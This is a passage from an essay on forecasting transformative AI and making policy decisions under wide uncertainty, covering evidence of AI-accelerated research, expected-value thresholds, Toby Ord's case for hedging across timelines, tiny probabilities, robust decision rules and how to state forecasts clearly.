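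Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is harder to classify. It does not directly measure adoption, but faster research could lead sooner to the robots and dependable agents that would remove the obstacles to adoption. METR found a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

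How much this should change a forecast for 2030 depends on what caused the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of it to AI but adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If spending is the main cause, the acceleration could end when investors stop increasing their funding. If AI is the main cause, it could continue, and economists would have more reason to raise their growth forecasts.

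Economic surprises should mainly change forecasts of growth rather than forecasts of AI progress. If firms' use of AI doubled in 2027 without any new model, a forecaster should expect more growth at every level of capability but barely change their estimate of the chance of rapid progress.

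## Using a wide forecast to decide and to inform

Planning only for the most likely outcome in a wide forecast is risky, because even that outcome may be improbable. In the *Broad Timelines* essay for Forethought, Toby Ord divides Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for advanced AI by US presidential term. The forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A plan that suits only arrival in the next term would therefore have a 65% chance of being wrong.

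The most likely outcome may also be one in which little is at stake. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for when to take a precaution. If it costs C and prevents a loss of L, it is worth taking when the chance of bad weather, p, is greater than C/L, because going without it loses p × L on average. In an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, a precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should take it whenever the chance of bad weather exceeds 10%, even if the weather will probably be fine.

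### A decision that depends on a 14% chance

Suppose a government is deciding whether to build a system that could pay benefits to millions of newly unemployed people and retrain them. Sarma and colleagues point out that such systems take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that waits for mass layoffs will be too late. The probabilities below are the economists' averages from Karger and colleagues. The costs are invented, in billions of dollars, and include the system itself and the harm from layoffs that the government handles badly.

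| AI progress by 2030 | Probability | Cost of building now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 4 | 0 |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 5 | 3 |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 20 | 100 |
| Expected cost | | 6.7 | 15.4 |

Building now has less than half the expected cost of waiting, entirely because it saves $80 billion if progress is rapid. Waiting is cheaper if progress is slow or moderate, and moderate progress is the most likely outcome.

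The government doesn't need an exact probability to make this decision. If progress is not rapid, building now wastes about $2.9 billion on average. Building is the better choice when

80 × p > 2.9 × (1 − p)

which holds whenever the chance of rapid progress, p, is above about 3.5%.

The answer also depends on how well the precaution works. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI could displace workers so suddenly that retraining would do little, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time. If building now saved only $10 billion under rapid progress, the threshold would rise to about 22%. The government should then wait or look for a better precaution, even if the outcome it fears is very bad.

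### Ord's argument for hedging

Ord, who favours a broad distribution over arrival dates for transformative AI, warns governments against treating uncertainty as permission to choose a convenient date. He compares a government that does this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before because the experts also say it might not.

The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty clears up. Ord thinks it is very unlikely to do so before transformative AI is almost here, and by then only hurried, blunt measures will be possible.

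Ord extends the volcano example in an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026). If the eruption comes within a year, the town has no time to build earthworks that divert the lava, so it needs an evacuation plan. If the eruption is ten years away, earthworks could save the town, but not if everyone spends the decade planning only for evacuation. The town should therefore start on both the evacuation plan and the earthworks.

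Hedging against AI arriving early means giving that scenario somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering each scenario's probability and the "leverage" of work aimed at it, meaning how much good the work would do if that scenario happened.

For example, suppose early arrival has a 20% chance, and work aimed at it has twice the leverage of work aimed at late arrival. If each doubling of effort adds as much benefit as the last, the best split is in proportion to probability times leverage:

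0.2 × 2 : 0.8 × 1 = 1 : 2

A third of the effort should then go to early arrival, instead of a fifth. Devoting 90% to early arrival would make sense only if work on it had 36 times the leverage.

Ord worries that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early dates rather than only hedging against them. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know how all their work is divided. He thinks governments make the opposite and bigger mistake of paying too little attention to early arrival.

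Planning only for transformative AI to arrive early means giving up projects that take years to have an effect, such as founding a research field or rising to a senior post in government. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Even a project that loses half its expected value because AI may arrive first is worth choosing over a quick one if it would otherwise have ten times the impact.

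Plans for AI arriving late also have to suit a different world. By 2035 the United States will have a different president, other companies may lead in AI, and China may make its own advanced chips. Winning favour with today's leading companies could be worthless by then. According to Forethought's paper, supporting candidates for junior political office is more valuable if AI comes late, because they need time to reach senior positions, while detailed plans that rely on existing safety techniques are most valuable if it comes early.

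A good argument for leaning towards early dates is that the work is often useful later too. Researchers who prepare for AI in 2028 can move on to other problems if it doesn't arrive, whereas a half-built institution is of little help if it does. But some work for late arrival can't be postponed, because a research field founded in 2034 can't be expected to be mature by 2035. Ord proposes that different people specialise in different dates, so one person can reasonably work only on early arrival as long as others cover the rest.

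### When tiny probabilities take over

A well-known weakness of expected-value reasoning, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that whoever describes the largest disaster could control every decision. Ord calculates that a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. By the same calculation, a one-in-a-million chance amounts to about 8,000. If the lives of all future generations count too, the total can be enormous however small the probability.

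One proposed remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero, but the result depends on how finely someone divides the risk. A 1% risk can be split into 1,000 scenarios, each with a 0.001% chance. A rule that ignored anything below 0.01% would then ignore the whole 1%. Any cut-off should therefore apply to the total risk.

The total risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is not tiny in this sense, since LEAP's median expert put it at 0.3%. But the effect of a particular precaution on that risk may well be tiny or unknown. If nobody has evidence about whether a precaution would raise or lower the risk, the size of the disaster is no reason to adopt it.

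Precaution also has drawbacks, which Sarma and colleagues think are easy to underweight. Badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, block defensive uses of AI, and discourage research. These harms are spread thinly and appear late, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Sarma and colleagues add that if planners always assume that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much, they can justify almost any amount of spending.

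In the unemployment example, suppose the same money and staff would have produced an extra $10 billion of benefits in schools and hospitals. Counting that loss raises the expected cost of building now to $16.7 billion, so waiting becomes the better choice.

### Choosing actions that work in every scenario

Sarma and colleagues recommend actions that would work reasonably well across many plausible futures. For governments, these include hiring technical experts and developing the ability to test AI systems, which would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different technology. Other policies depend on when transformative AI is expected, such as strict near-term safety requirements if it is expected soon, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it isn't.

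They also argue that different policies should respond to different evidence. Security measures should follow demonstrations of what AI can do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Help for workers can follow measured job losses, if the system for delivering it already exists.

Climate economists use two formal rules for choosing an action when they can't agree on probabilities. The max-min rule is to choose the action with the least bad worst case. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes this rule as often too conservative. The minimax regret rule is to choose the action whose largest regret across scenarios is smallest. An action's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best action for that scenario. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026)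 summarizes the approach with the question "what happens if we are wrong?"

Building the unemployment system now is the better choice under both rules. Its worst case costs $20 billion, compared with $100 billion for waiting, and its largest regret is $4 billion, compared with $80 billion.

But neither rule uses probabilities, so both would still favour building even if rapid progress had only a one-in-a-million chance. This makes the problem of tiny probabilities worse unless someone first removes the scenarios too unlikely to matter, which requires at least a rough judgement of probability.

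Ord also objects to letting regret guide a choice of career or project. People may expect to feel foolish if AI makes years of their work obsolete, but that feeling wouldn't mean they had made the wrong decision.

Expected value is the better method when forecasters can at least agree on a range of probabilities. They can work out the probability at which the best action changes, then see how many credible forecasts fall on each side. In the original unemployment example the threshold is 3.5%, and at least three-quarters of the economists gave rapid progress a higher probability than that, so most of them should favour building the system even though their forecasts differ. If the threshold were 10%, their median forecast, they would be evenly split. The government could then take a cheap step that keeps its options open, such as designing the system and passing the necessary law without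 building it yet.

### How to state a wide forecast

People often misunderstand a forecast given as a single year. Ord suggests that almost everyone would take "4 years" to mean roughly three to five. If advanced AI hasn't arrived by then, they may dismiss both the forecast and the people who made it. He imagines a policymaker summing up Kokotajlo's distribution by saying that advanced AI could come next year or six presidential terms from now. Ord prefers this to "4 years", although it leaves out some of the distribution. A forecaster can briefly convey more by giving two points on the distribution, such as the chance of arrival within five years and the median date.

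A full forecast gives a probability for each outcome band, as in the earlier table of outcomes for 2030. It also defines each threshold and date clearly enough for a stranger to judge the result. The forecaster should list the conditions they assumed and the observations that would change their probabilities.

Forecasters should also state how they assume people will react to the forecast. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which can speed up development. A warning can have the opposite effect, and if it leads a government to prevent a disaster, the absence of the disaster doesn't show that the warning was wrong. Sarma and colleagues also point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given policy would change that chance. A forecast meant to guide policy should therefore give one probability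 with the policy and another without it.

Dario Amodei's early-2025 forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" shows why these details matter. He expected it "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly by 2030, with profound economic, societal and security implications. "Possibly" could mean 10% or 60%, and people could argue for years about whether the forecast had come true. Here is how someone with a similar view could have put it at the time. The threshold and all the numbers are invented and are not Amodei's.

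There is a 35% chance that, by the end of 2027, an independent panel finds that AI outperforms leading specialists in at least nine out of ten scientific fields, on projects that take a person a month. There is a 60% chance that this first happens from 2028 to 2030, and a 5% chance that it happens later or never. If it happens by the end of 2030, there is a 60% chance that US economic growth in 2030 is below 3%, a 30% chance that it is from 3% to 6%, and a 10% chance that it is above 6%. These figures assume that spending on computing power keeps growing, that no war cuts off the supply of advanced chips, and that governments do not limit the training of new models. If no AI system can reliably complete week-long projects by the end of 2026, the probability for the end of 2027 should fall from 35% to 10%. If independent evaluators find by the end of 2026 that AI has doubled the pace of AI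 research, that probability should rise to 50%.

The security implications would need their own outcome bands, but readers can check the first forecast at the end of 2027, and they can see that the speaker is much less sure about the economy than about AI. Multiplying the 95% chance that AI reaches this level by 2030 by the 10% chance of growth above 6% gives a 9.5% chance of both.
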